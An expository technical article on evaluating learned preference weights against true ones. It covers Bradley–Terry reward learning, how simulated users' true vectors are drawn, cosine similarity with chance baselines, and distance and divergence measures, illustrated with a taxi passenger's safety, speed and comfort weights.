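# Measuring how close learned preference weights are to the true ones

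## Preference weights and where the true ones come from

Preference weights are numbers that set how much each of several objectives counts when a person judges an outcome. A passenger in a self-driving taxi, for example, wants safety, speed and comfort, but seldom equally, and a company that wants to please her must estimate how she would balance them. Image generators, chatbots and robots that serve drinks raise the same problem. Researchers usually write the weights as a vector w and estimate it from the person's choices. To judge how good the estimate is, they need a measure of closeness, and the literature has many. They often also need a correct vector to compare the estimate against, which only an artificial user can supply.

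### Reward as a weighted sum

The usual model starts from features, written φ, which are the measured quantities of an outcome. Each weight multiplies its feature, and the sum is the person's reward:

$$\text{reward} = w\cdot\varphi = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \dots + w_n\varphi_n$$

Suppose the taxi can take a back road that scores 9 for safety, 4 for speed and 6 for comfort, or a motorway that scores 6, 8 and 5. The passenger's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The back road's weighted total is 0.5×9 + 0.3×4 + 0.2×6 = 6.9 and the motorway's is 6.4, so she prefers the back road. Someone in more of a hurry, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, would prefer the motorway, by 6.8 to 5.9.

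*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) names the same three goals for an autonomous car and combines rewards in this way. Other papers weight more abstract objectives. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) weights human values, and *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weights 50 visual dimensions that it distills from about 512 image attributes.

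A weight is hard to interpret without the units of its feature. If the company starts to score safety out of 100 instead of 10, the safety weight must be divided by ten to keep the passenger's judgements the same. Two weight vectors are comparable only when they apply to the same features on the same scales. This is one reason to standardise the features first, as Bai and colleagues do in their simulations.

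### Learning the weights from choices

Few people could state their weights if asked. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that people cannot reliably give even a single robot movement a numerical score. Comparisons are easier, so the learner shows the person two options, and the person picks the one they prefer.

To get from answers to weights, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring option a to option b a logistic function of the difference in reward:

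$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\, w\cdot(\varphi_a-\varphi_b)\right)}$$

β sets how consistent the chooser is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the option with the higher reward. Many papers leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. The back road's reward is 0.5 higher than the other route's, so with β = 1 the passenger takes the back road 62% of the time. With β = 10 she takes it more than 99% of the time.

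The learner then looks for the weights under which the recorded answers were most probable. With φ⁺ for the features of the chosen option in each pair and φ⁻ for those of the rejected one, and β set at 1, the estimate ŵ is

$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-w\cdot(\varphi_i^{+}-\varphi_i^{-})\right)} \;-\; \gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues use this method to fit a separate weight vector for each user of an image generator. Biyik and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors, update it after each answer, and use its mean as ŵ.

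### Simulated users and real people

A simulated user is a program that holds a weight vector w* and answers preference questions from it, often with some noise. Because the experimenter chose w*, she can compare the learned weights ŵ with it and see what the learner got wrong. According to *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023), simulated users play such a large part in robotics research because real users' reward functions are generally unknown.

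Biyik and colleagues tested both simulated and human users. For each of five simulated tasks, they generated 100 random true vectors and had noiseless simulated users answer 60 questions each (90 in the hardest task). Because they knew w*, they could plot how closely ŵ approached it as the answers came in. They also recruited ten people, who answered 150 questions per task about driving or tossing an object into a basket. These people's true weights were unknown, so Biyik and colleagues instead describe the learned weights and report that about 70 questions were enough for driving that looked safe and sensible.

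A real person may have no true vector, not even a hidden one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state as an assumption that reward is a weighted sum. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) lists ways people depart from this assumption: they may attend to features that the robot does not measure, weigh features non-linearly, or be unsure of their answers.

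Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and model a person as holding several priorities, each with its own authority and with no fixed rate of exchange between them. Someone who must decide whether a runaway trolley spares her mother or a thousand strangers may have no settled answer, and any answer an experimenter forces her to give can be arbitrary. Other priorities concern a whole policy. For example, a person who wants harm not to fall disproportionately on one group cannot judge a single case without knowing what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and related models are the special case of their model in which neither complication arises.

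The paper's argument is formal, and its learning experiments use simulated choosers, so it doesn't show how often real people fall outside the special case. A weighted sum may describe a taxi passenger's preferences fairly well but describe choices in a moral dilemma badly. Either way, a vector fitted to a real person's answers is an estimate, and there are no independently known true weights to check it against. In a simulation the true weights are known, but the results apply to people only to the extent that people choose as the program does.

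### How experiments draw the true vector

Somebody has to pick w*, and researchers pick it at random from quite different sets.

Mu and colleagues draw the true weights uniformly from the simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so each entry is a share of the person's total concern. Wilde and Alonso-Mora draw them uniformly from the unit cube, where each weight lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) draws directions on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1, and sets the length of the users' vectors separately.

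The choice affects which kinds of users the simulation contains. On the sphere, weights can be negative, so some users dislike what others like. That is reasonable for a style of painting but odd for safety in a taxi. The cube and the simplex both exclude such users, but they give different distributions. With three objectives, uniform draws from the cube, each divided by its sum, are concentrated near equal weights, where they are 27 times as dense as at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. (A ray from the origin through equal weights leaves the cube at three times the distance at which it crosses the simplex, while a ray through a corner leaves the cube where it crosses the simplex, and volume grows with the third power of distance.) Uniform draws from the simplex are equally dense everywhere. A method whose estimates tend towards equal weights will therefore look better on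 users drawn from the cube.

Other designs aim for strong preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives each synthetic participant two or three active dimensions, with positive or negative weights of magnitude 1.5 to 3.0, and sets the rest to zero. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) makes each weight a power of ten with an exponent between −2 and 2, so one objective can count ten thousand times as much as another. *PersonalLLM* (2024), a test bed for language models that adapt to their users, simulates 1,000 users at a time and varies a parameter α to produce populations with different mixes of preferences.

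The studies also differ in how simulated users answer. Biyik and colleagues simulate users who never err, while those in *From Weights to Words* choose with Bradley–Terry noise. In the logic-puzzle study, users can say they are indifferent, and the authors assume a further 10% chance that an answer is mislabelled.

### What choices can fix

If the passenger never errs and takes the back road, the learner can subtract one set of features from the other and conclude that 3w₁ − 4w₂ + w₃ > 0. In Wilde and colleagues' geometric description, the answer divides the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and rules out one side. With more answers, the remaining vectors form a cone that narrows around w*.

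The inequalities never determine the length of w*, because if w satisfies all of them, so do 2w and 100w. With enough varied questions, a noiseless chooser's answers determine only the direction of w*, meaning the ratios between the weights. In the noiseless model of Wilde and colleagues, the length remains undetermined even when users mark on a slider how strongly they prefer one option. Theslider is scaled to the largest reward gap among the available options, so doubling the weights doubles both that gap and the gap between the two options shown, which leaves the slider position unchanged.

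The questions have to vary for the answers to reveal the direction of the weights. If every faster route offered lost exactly as many points in comfort as it gained in speed, the answers would depend only on the difference between the speed and comfort weights. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a related example, in which the learner sees a driver speeding only when he is late. No amount of the same evidence can show whether he enjoys speed or is only in a hurry.

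*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise carry more information about the reward than perfect ones do. If the back road is better, a perfect chooser takes it every time, whether the gap in reward is small or large. A noisy chooser takes it 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 73% if the gap is 1, so the gap can be estimated from how often she makes mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited data, exactly this form of noise, and a fixed β.

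Nobody knows a real person's β, and the formula contains β and w only as a product. A passenger with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 2 takes the back road 73% of the time. So does a passenger with weights (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) and β = 1, and their choice probabilities also match for every other pair of routes. Their choices therefore can't distinguish someone who cares strongly but chooses carelessly from someone who cares mildly but chooses carefully. The simulator in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* avoids this problem by giving the learner β.

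The length of ŵ can even be an artefact of the software. Bai and colleagues label their synthetic pairs without noise and then fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. Once a vector fits every answer, lengthening it makes those answers more probable under the model, so without a penalty the best fit would be infinitely long. The penalty γ keeps the length finite, so the length depends on the experimenter's choice of γ as well as on the data.

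### Putting vectors on a common scale

For these reasons, researchers have to normalise weights before comparing them. Suppose a fit to the taxi passenger returns (3.0, 1.5, 0.5). Most of the difference between this vector and her true weights, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is in length. Dividing the fitted weights by their sum, 5, gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which ranks every pair of routes as the raw fit did.

Dividing by the sum works for non-negative weights and puts the vector on the simplex. It can fail badly when the weights have mixed signs. For example, the entries of (2.0, −2.5, 0) sum to −0.5, and dividing by that reverses every preference. Dividing by the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, works for any vector except zero and puts it on the unit sphere. The passenger's weights become roughly (0.81, 0.49, 0.32). Biyik and colleagues restrict the learner to vectors of length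 at most 1, rather than exactly 1.

Suppose the passenger's true weights on the simplex for safety, speed and comfort are **w\* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)**, and two methods estimate them by questioning her. One returns **A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)**, which moves a tenth of the total weight from comfort to safety. The other returns **B = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)**, which moves a tenth from safety to comfort and leaves speed and comfort tied. The uniform guess **U = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)** uses no data from her, so a score for A or B means little without U's score for comparison.

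### Four questions about an estimate

"How close is ŵ to w*?" can stand for several questions, and each has its own measures.

| Question | Typical measures | Needs w*? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the numbers close? | Cosine similarity (from the angle between the vectors), distances, rank order | Yes |
| Is the behaviour good? | Regret, the true reward lost by acting on ŵ | Yes |
| Does ŵ predict choices? | Accuracy or likelihood on answers kept out of the fit | No |
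| Do people prefer the result? | Human win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons that a system wins against a baseline | No |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora call measures of the first three kinds parameter-based, reward-based and predictive. When an experiment has many users, the first question also covers how the error is spread across them, since a small average error can hide large errors for a few of them.

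Which rows a researcher can use depends on whether w* exists. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people mostly use reward learning when the true reward is unknown, so they can't evaluate the result directly. Bai and colleagues specified true vectors for their five synthetic users. They had none for 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image choices, so they reported how well the fitted weights predicted each user's remaining choices.

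## Cosine similarity between learned and true weights

An experimenter who knows w* can score a learned vector by the angle between the two. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos(\hat w, w^*) = \frac{\hat w\cdot w^*}{\lVert\hat w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w* point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when ŵ reverses every preference. Because it divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, multiplying ŵ by a positive number doesn't change the score. This suits noiseless comparisons, which determine the direction of the weights but not their length.

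For the taxi passenger, w* is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and estimate A is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the numerator is 0.5×0.6 + 0.3×0.3 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.41. The product of the two lengths is 0.418, so A scores 0.41/0.418 = 0.981. Estimate B, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), scores 0.974, and the uniform guess U scores 0.937.

Some serious errors lower the score only slightly or not at all. The vector (6, 3, 1) also scores 0.981, because it is ten times A. But under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, A predicts that the passenger takes the back road over the motorway 67% of the time, while the longer vector predicts 99.9%. The true figure is 62%. An estimate that gave comfort no weight, (0.625, 0.375, 0), would score 0.946, which is still better than U. One form of the KL divergence, a measure from information theory, is infinite for that estimate.

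### The "alignment metric" in robotics

Robotics papers often call cosine similarity the alignment metric. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, credit the metric to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), who used comparisons between trajectories to teach a simulated car in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. To test convergence, Bıyık and Sadigh computed the cosine between a random true weight vector and the mean of the learner's probability distribution over weights. A value near 1 means the estimate points in almost exactly the same direction as the true vector.

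Later work has used the name "alignment" for other quantities. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, averages the cosines of many vectors sampled from the distribution, which can give a much lower number than the cosine of their mean. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), an alignment metric is any measure of how similarly two reward functions behave, and the experimenter chooses which one to use. The learner then chooses the questions expected to leave the remaining candidate vectors most alike on that measure. Comparing "alignment" scores across papers therefore requires checking the formulas first.

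*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) rescales the cosine to an error between 0 and 1 and names two shortcomings. First, a small error in the weights can still lead a robot to a poor path, which is what regret measures. Second, the error is unsuitable as a test error because it is the same for every task. If the taxi company moves to a new town with very different roads, estimate A still scores 0.981. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge such drawbacks and report the likelihood of held-out answers alongside the cosine.

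### What a guess would score

U, a guess made without any data, scores as high as 0.937 because the passenger's weights are all positive and fairly even. Two non-negative vectors are never more than 90° apart, and equal weights over three objectives score at least 0.577 against any non-negative vector, even one that puts all its weight on a single objective.

The chance level depends on how the experimenter draws the true weights. If two vectors have many independent entries with the same distribution, their cosine tends to the square of an entry's mean divided by the mean of its square. Entries uniform between 0 and 1 have mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3, which gives 0.75. Exponential entries with mean 1 have mean square 2, which gives 0.5. Dividing exponential entries by their sum gives a uniform draw from the simplex and doesn't change the cosine, so the limit is also 0.5 for users whose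 weights are drawn that way. In both cases, a vector of equal weights tends to have a higher cosine with the true weights than a random vector does.

| Source of the true weights | A second random draw scores | Equal weights score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cube | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Simplex | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Unit sphere | 0 on average | 0 on average |

These values are limits as the number of objectives grows. A method that scored 0.85 on users from the cube would do slightly worse than no learning, while the same score on users from the sphere would be strong evidence of learning. Even with only three objectives, a random direction on the sphere scores above 0.937 about 3% of the time. A reported cosine therefore needs a baseline for comparison, and equal weights are the natural choice when no weight can be negative.

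On the sphere, the spread around zero also shrinks as features are added, with a standard deviation of 1/√n for n features. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,096 features, the internal numbers with which a language model represents a response. With that many features, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05, though small, is unlikely to arise by chance. The paper compares the weights that best fit a whole population of users with directions representing eleven named concepts, such as helpfulness and confidence. Seven of the concepts beat a baseline of 10,000 random directions.

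The concept directions were themselves estimates, so a cosine above chance wasn't enough. Eldagla and colleagues derived each direction from example texts written by a language model. When a second model wrote the texts for six concepts, the two versions of each concept had an average cosine of 0.67, and the cosine for "repetition" was −0.25. Estimates from two halves of one model's texts agreed more closely, with an average cosine of roughly 0.95. A simulated user with a known w* avoids this problem because the reference vector has no error.

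### From an angle to wrong choices

Under one assumption about the options, the angle θ gives the share of choices that ŵ gets wrong. Let Δ be the first route's features minus the second's. A passenger who never errs takes the first route when w*·Δ is positive, and the learner predicts that she will when ŵ·Δ is positive. Only the component of Δ in the plane of w* and ŵ affects either sign. In that plane, each vector has a line of indifference at right angles to it, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. The prediction is wrong when this component falls in either of the two opposite wedges of angle θ between the lines.

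Now assume that Δ is equally likely to point in any direction. This holds when the feature differences are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and the same variance. The two wedges then take up 2θ of the full 2π, so

$$P(\text{wrong prediction}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

| Estimate | Cosine | Angle | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.981 | 11.3° | 6.3% |
| B | 0.974 | 13.2° | 7.3% |
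| U | 0.937 | 20.5° | 11.4% |

The last column is easier to interpret than the cosines. Compared with guessing, A removes 45% of the errors and B removes 36%.

The formula also shows that the cosine compresses differences near 1. For small angles the shortfall from 1 is about θ²/2, so halving the angle cuts the shortfall to a quarter. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to 4.5% wrong predictions and 0.999 to 1.4%. A plot of cosine against the number of questions can therefore look flat while the learner is still removing most of its remaining errors.

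### Units and trade-offs

If the company scores safety out of 100 instead of 10 and the safety weights are divided by 10 to match, the predictions stay the same but the cosines change. A falls to 0.964, B rises to 0.980, and the old uniform guess, U, rises to 0.979, so U now has a higher cosine than A even though it was made without data. A's advantage over U was mostly in safety, where errors now barely affect the angle because the weights are small.

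The repair is to weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the feature differences:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\hat w, w^*) = \frac{\hat w^{\top}\Sigma\, w^*}{\sqrt{\hat w^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat w}\;\sqrt{w^{*\top}\Sigma\, w^*}}$$

Rescoring safety multiplies its spread by ten and divides its weight by ten, so these changes cancel. The weighting also extends the θ/π result to features that have unequal spreads or are correlated. If Δ is Gaussian with mean zero, it can be written as Σ^{1/2}z, where z is equally likely to point in any direction. Then w·Δ equals (Σ^{1/2}w)·z, and the earlier argument applies to the transformed weights, so the share of wrong predictions is arccos(cos_Σ)/π. With mean-zero differences, cos_Σ is also the correlation between the reward differences that the two weight vectors assign, which links it to the Pearson distance between reward functions.

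Real options seldom vary equally in all directions. Suppose the three features vary by equal amounts from route to route, but faster routes tend to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.8 between differences in speed and differences in safety.

| Estimate | Plain cosine | Plain cosine, safety out of 100 | Weighted cosine with the trade-off | Wrong predictions with the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
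| A | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.941 | 11.0% |
| B | 0.974 | 0.980 | 0.931 | 11.9% |
| U | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.813 | 19.8% |

Routes that are both safer and faster, which score higher under almost any positive weights, have become rare. Most of the remaining choices depend on the exact ratio between the safety and speed weights, so using each estimate leads to many more mistakes.

Correlated features can also make the plain cosine greatly understate how often two sets of weights prefer the same response. Eldagla and colleagues compared their population-wide weights with those of the pretrained reward model they had started from, using PRISM and Community Alignment, two public collections of people's choices between chatbot responses. The cosines were 0.012 and 0.055, close to a right angle, so θ/π would predict disagreement on nearly half of all pairs. But the two sets of weights gave the pairs scores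 that had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75, which for Gaussian scores with mean zero means disagreement on about 28% and 23% of pairs. The vectors differed mostly in directions in which the responses hardly varied.

A drawback of the weighted cosine is that it depends on the set of options used to compute Σ. The new town would have its own covariance matrix, so the same estimate would get a different score there. A researcher therefore has to report which options she used.

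### One vector or a whole belief

A learner that keeps a probability distribution over weights offers two things to score. Suppose every candidate vector w has length 1, as does w*, and let w̄ be the average of the candidates. The cosine of the mean and the expected cosine are

$$\rho = \frac{\bar w\cdot w^*}{\lVert\bar w\rVert}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w\cdot w^*] = \bar w\cdot w^* = \lVert\bar w\rVert\,\rho$$

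*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses the expected cosine because ρ, the cosine between the average weight vector and w*, can be high while the learner is still uncertain. If a single answer rules out half the sphere and the remaining half happens to be centred on w*, the average of the remaining vectors points exactly along w*. ρ is then 1 after one question, although the learner still can't exclude vectors almost 90° from w*. The expected cosine is only 0.5 with three features and 0.27 with nine.

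An expected cosine of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could come from that half-sphere or from a learner that is certain of a vector 60° from the truth. Dividing the expected cosine by ρ gives the length of w̄, which is near 1 when the candidates cluster tightly, so reporting both the expected cosine and ρ separates error from uncertainty.

Mirenzi and Admoni apply the measure to a robot with several teachers, none of whom sees what the others have taught. At the start of a teacher's turn, the robot can make a statement about what it has learned so far by showing a pair of options. One kind of statement summarises the average of the robot's belief. They call the other kind ToM-2, after second-order theory of mind. The robot estimates what the teacher thinks the robot has learned and picks the statement that best corrects the teacher's error.

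The simulations used true vectors drawn uniformly from the sphere, with 10 to 30 features, and ran for 50 trials. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach an expected cosine of 0.8. Four teachers who always knew the robot's exact belief needed 0.8 rounds per feature, teachers who received ToM-2 statements needed 0.95, and teachers who received no statements needed 1.1. On the sphere, a random guess has an expected cosine of zero, so reaching 0.8 requires real learning. For users drawn from the cube, equal weights would usually exceed 0.8.

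More features require more rounds because the directions within a fixed angle of w* fill a share of the sphere that shrinks exponentially as features are added, while each question the learner chooses at best halves the remaining candidates. Mirenzi and Admoni derive from this a lower bound on the number of questions that grows in proportion to the number of features. The bound is loose. For 30 features and a target cosine similarity of 0.8, it is about 7 questions, but their simulated learner took roughly 48.

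They also ran a study in which 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The experimenters assigned the goal by showing each participant a picture of the correct arrangement, so they knew the nine true weights even though the teachers were human. The study therefore doesn't reveal w* for anyone's own taste. Participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see.

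ToM-2 statements gave a higher final expected cosine than no statements or summary statements, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person difference, respectively). Mirenzi and Admoni also measured how much regret participants removed in their own rounds. Participants removed more regret with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (0.24 standard deviations), but the 0.07 advantage over summaries was not statistically significant. The final cosine also reflects the co-teacher's rounds, so the choice between cosine and regret may not explain why the results differ.

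### Five simulated users of an image generator

Bai and colleagues' image-generation study shows how much a baseline can change how we interpret a result. Each simulated user had weights on five image scores: match to the prompt, aesthetic appeal, colourfulness, and two models of general human preference. One user had equal weights, two had fairly even weights, and two had weights concentrated on fewer scores. The learner saw 100 noiseless choices per user, and Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with three samples of images. They list the true weight vectors, so we can calculate what equal weights would have scored.

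| Simulated user's weights | Cosine of learned weights | Cosine of equal weights | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.869 | 1.000 | 90.0% |
| Fairly even, first user | 0.870 | 0.992 | 90.7% |
| Fairly even, second user | 0.883 | 0.969 | 88.7% |
| Concentrated, first user | 0.990 | 0.742 | 91.0% |
| Concentrated, second user | 0.939 | 0.868 | 90.7% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that exact weights are hard to recover from limited feedback, even in this controlled setting. Three of the five learned vectors are further from the true weights than a guess of equal weights. In the first row, the true weights are equal, so no method could beat that guess. Learning came closer than the guess only for the two users with concentrated weights, and the gain was large for the first of them.

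The learned weights predicted 89% to 91% of held-out choices for all five users, although their cosines ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The θ/π formula would give 83.5% for the equal-weights user and 95.5% for the first concentrated one. Correlated features are a likely reason the actual accuracies differed less. For the second fairly even user, the learned weight on one of the two human-preference models was 0.44, twice the true 0.22, and the weight on the aesthetic score was zero instead of 0.11. If images that do well on one score tend to do well on the other, this shift changes few choices. A covariance-weighted cosine would test this explanation. The standard deviation of accuracy across the three samples ranged from one to six percentage points, so the small differences between users mean little.

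The reported cosines are for the average of the three fitted vectors. Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, so the individual fits probably had lower cosines.

### Whose weights are they?

When there are many users, a high cosine may show only that the learner has found the preferences they share. Suppose a second taxi passenger has true weights of (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Estimate A, which the company learned from the first passenger, has a cosine of 0.981 with the first passenger's true weights and 0.995 with the second's. A matches the second passenger better than the first, which is a problem if the company wants to personalise its service.

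Eldagla and colleagues measure this with the user-to-axis match, which is the fraction of users whose learned direction has a higher cosine with their own true direction than with any other user's. Chance level is 1/N for N users, so it is higher for smaller groups.

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part shared by the population and a personal deviation. They compared it with LoRe, an earlier method that requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Both methods learn a small set of reward directions together with each user's weights on them. Mixing the directions and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so raw weights from two fits can have almost any cosine. They therefore multiply the weights by the learned directions and compare the resulting vectors in the original feature space.

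The main test population had 60 simulated users, who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All judged the same 1,200 responses, which yielded 14,400 comparisons. On one split of the data, the direction fitted to each user predicted 91% of that user's held-out choices, while a single direction for everyone predicted 52%, so the personal directions held information about individuals.

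Identifying users from their learned weights was harder. Across 12 paired runs with populations of varying similarity, Reward Basis Decomposition correctly matched 15.6 percentage points more users than LoRe, with a standard error of 4.8, and had the higher match rate in 10 of the runs. Its match rate was well above chance, but about half the users' learned weights were still closer in direction to another user's true weights than to their own.

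The match rate also depends on how different the simulated users are, because when two users' true vectors are close together, even a good estimate for one can land nearer the other's. Eldagla and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at the same level of separation between users. Raw concept weights could overstate that separation because the concepts' scales differed by a factor of five. Some pairs of users who looked distinct by their raw weights had a cosine of about 0.95 between the directions that actually generated their choices.

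## Distances, divergences and rank order between weight vectors

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two weight vectors. After scaling each vector to sum to 1, a researcher can also subtract one from the other, or treat both as ways of splitting the same total. For the taxi passenger, whose true weights w* are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), these measures differ on whether A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or B = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is the better estimate. The estimate **Z = (0.625, 0.375, 0)**, which gives comfort no weight, shows how each measure treats a dropped objective. The uniform guess U is again the baseline.

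### L1, L2 and mean squared error

The simplest measures add up the errors on the n individual weights:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |\hat w_i - w^*_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat w_i - w^*_i)^2}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat w_i - w^*_i)^2$$

A's weight is 0.1 too high for safety and 0.1 too low for comfort. Its L1 distance is 0.2, its L2 distance is 0.141 and its mean squared error (MSE) is 0.0067. B has the same errors with opposite signs, so it scores the same as A on all three measures.

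L1 distance is the easiest to interpret. When both vectors sum to 1, half the L1 distance is the share of the total weight placed on the wrong objectives, which is 10% for A. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports an average L1 error over ten random seeds of 0.1363 for its own method and 0.1393 for logistic regression. The methods therefore misplace 6.8% and 7.0% of the weight, a difference too small to choose between them. L1 distance also limits how wrong an estimate can be about the gap in reward between two options. If the company scores every feature from 0 to 10, A's error in the gap between two routes is at most 0.2×10 = 2 points.

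L2 squares the errors, so one large error raises it more than several small ones with the same total. The estimate (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) has the same L1 distance as A but a lower L2 distance, 0.122, because the extra safety weight comes from two objectives instead of one. MSE ranks estimates of the same vector just as L2 does, but its scale depends on the number of objectives. On the simplex, MSE can't exceed 2/n for n objectives, which is 0.67 for three and 0.04 for fifty, so an MSE of 0.03 would be good with three objectives but terrible with fifty.

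All three measures depend on the length of the vectors. The vector (6, 3, 1) ranks every pair of routes as A does, yet its L2 distance from w* is 6.18. The results also depend on how the vectors are normalised. If the researcher divides by Euclidean length instead of by the sum, L2 becomes √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between the vectors, and so gives the same information as the cosine. A and B tie when the weights are divided by their sum, but with Euclidean normalisation A is closer to w*, at a distance of 0.197 compared with 0.229 for B.

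### KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares weights by their ratios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w^*\Vert\hat w) = \sum_i w^*_i \ln\frac{w^*_i}{\hat w_i}$$

For A this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.047. For B it is 0.030, so KL prefers B.

KL comes from information theory, where it measures how much worse someone predicts random events if she believes the probabilities are ŵ when they are really w*. A passenger doesn't draw an objective at random when she picks a route, so KL loses this meaning when applied to preference weights and is only a way of scoring errors, even though weights on the simplex look like probabilities.

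KL divergence is infinite whenever the learner gives zero weight to an objective that the user cares about even slightly. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the learned weights predicted most of one simulated user's choices, but the learned weight on the aesthetic score was zero, so KL would be infinite. KL also isn't defined for negative weights, so it can't be used for users whose weights are drawn from the sphere.

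KL also depends on the order of its arguments. KL(ŵ‖w*) is 0.223 for Z, but it becomes infinite if the learner gives weight to an objective whose true weight is zero. Anyone reporting a KL divergence therefore needs to state the order.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each vector with their midpoint m:

$$\mathrm{JS}(w^*,\hat w) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(w^*\Vert m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat w\Vert m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(w^*+\hat w)$$

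It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, or 1 if the logarithms are to base 2. It still requires non-negative weights.

| Estimate | L1 | L2 | KL(w*‖ŵ) | KL(ŵ‖w*) | JS | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.981 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.974 |
| U | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.017 | 0.937 |
| Z | 0.400 | 0.247 | infinite | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.946 |

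Whether Z or U is closer to w* also depends on the measure. Z is better than U on the cosine but worse in every other column, and on JS it is more than four times as far from w*.

Some papers use these formulas for purposes other than scoring recovery. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent whose priorities shift with its situation, as when someone waiting in a queue gets hungrier. Its training objective includes three such terms, none of which compares predicted weights with w*. A KL term keeps the agent's belief about the weights close to a fixed prior, a squared L2 term measures the distance between the predicted weights and the most promising of several sampled candidates, and a cosine term compares the predicted weights with the agent's returns on each objective.

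### Why A and B change places

A and B make errors of the same size on the same two objectives, so the reversal must come from the direction of the errors.

A is closer to w* by cosine because it is the longer vector. Moving weight from comfort to safety, which gives A, lengthens the vector because safety is already the larger weight, while moving weight the other way shortens it. The part of the error perpendicular to w* is 0.133 in both cases, and the same perpendicular error makes a smaller angle on a longer vector.

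KL(w*‖ŵ) is lower for B than for A because A halves a small weight. When errors are small, the divergence is roughly half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the true weight. That gives 0.035 for both A and B, so an error on comfort adds a lot in either direction. But the logarithm makes a cut in a weight add more to the exact divergence than an equal increase subtracts. When A halves comfort, it adds 0.2 ln 2 = 0.139, while B's increase from 0.2 to 0.3 subtracts only 0.081. The safety terms favour A, but by slightly less (0.203, against 0.220 for comfort).

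The same reversal occurs for any pair of unequal true weights. If one estimate shifts some weight from the smaller to the larger, and another shifts the same amount in the opposite direction, the first is closer to the true weights by cosine and the second is closer by KL. A researcher who reports only KL will therefore tend to favour methods that err towards equal weights.

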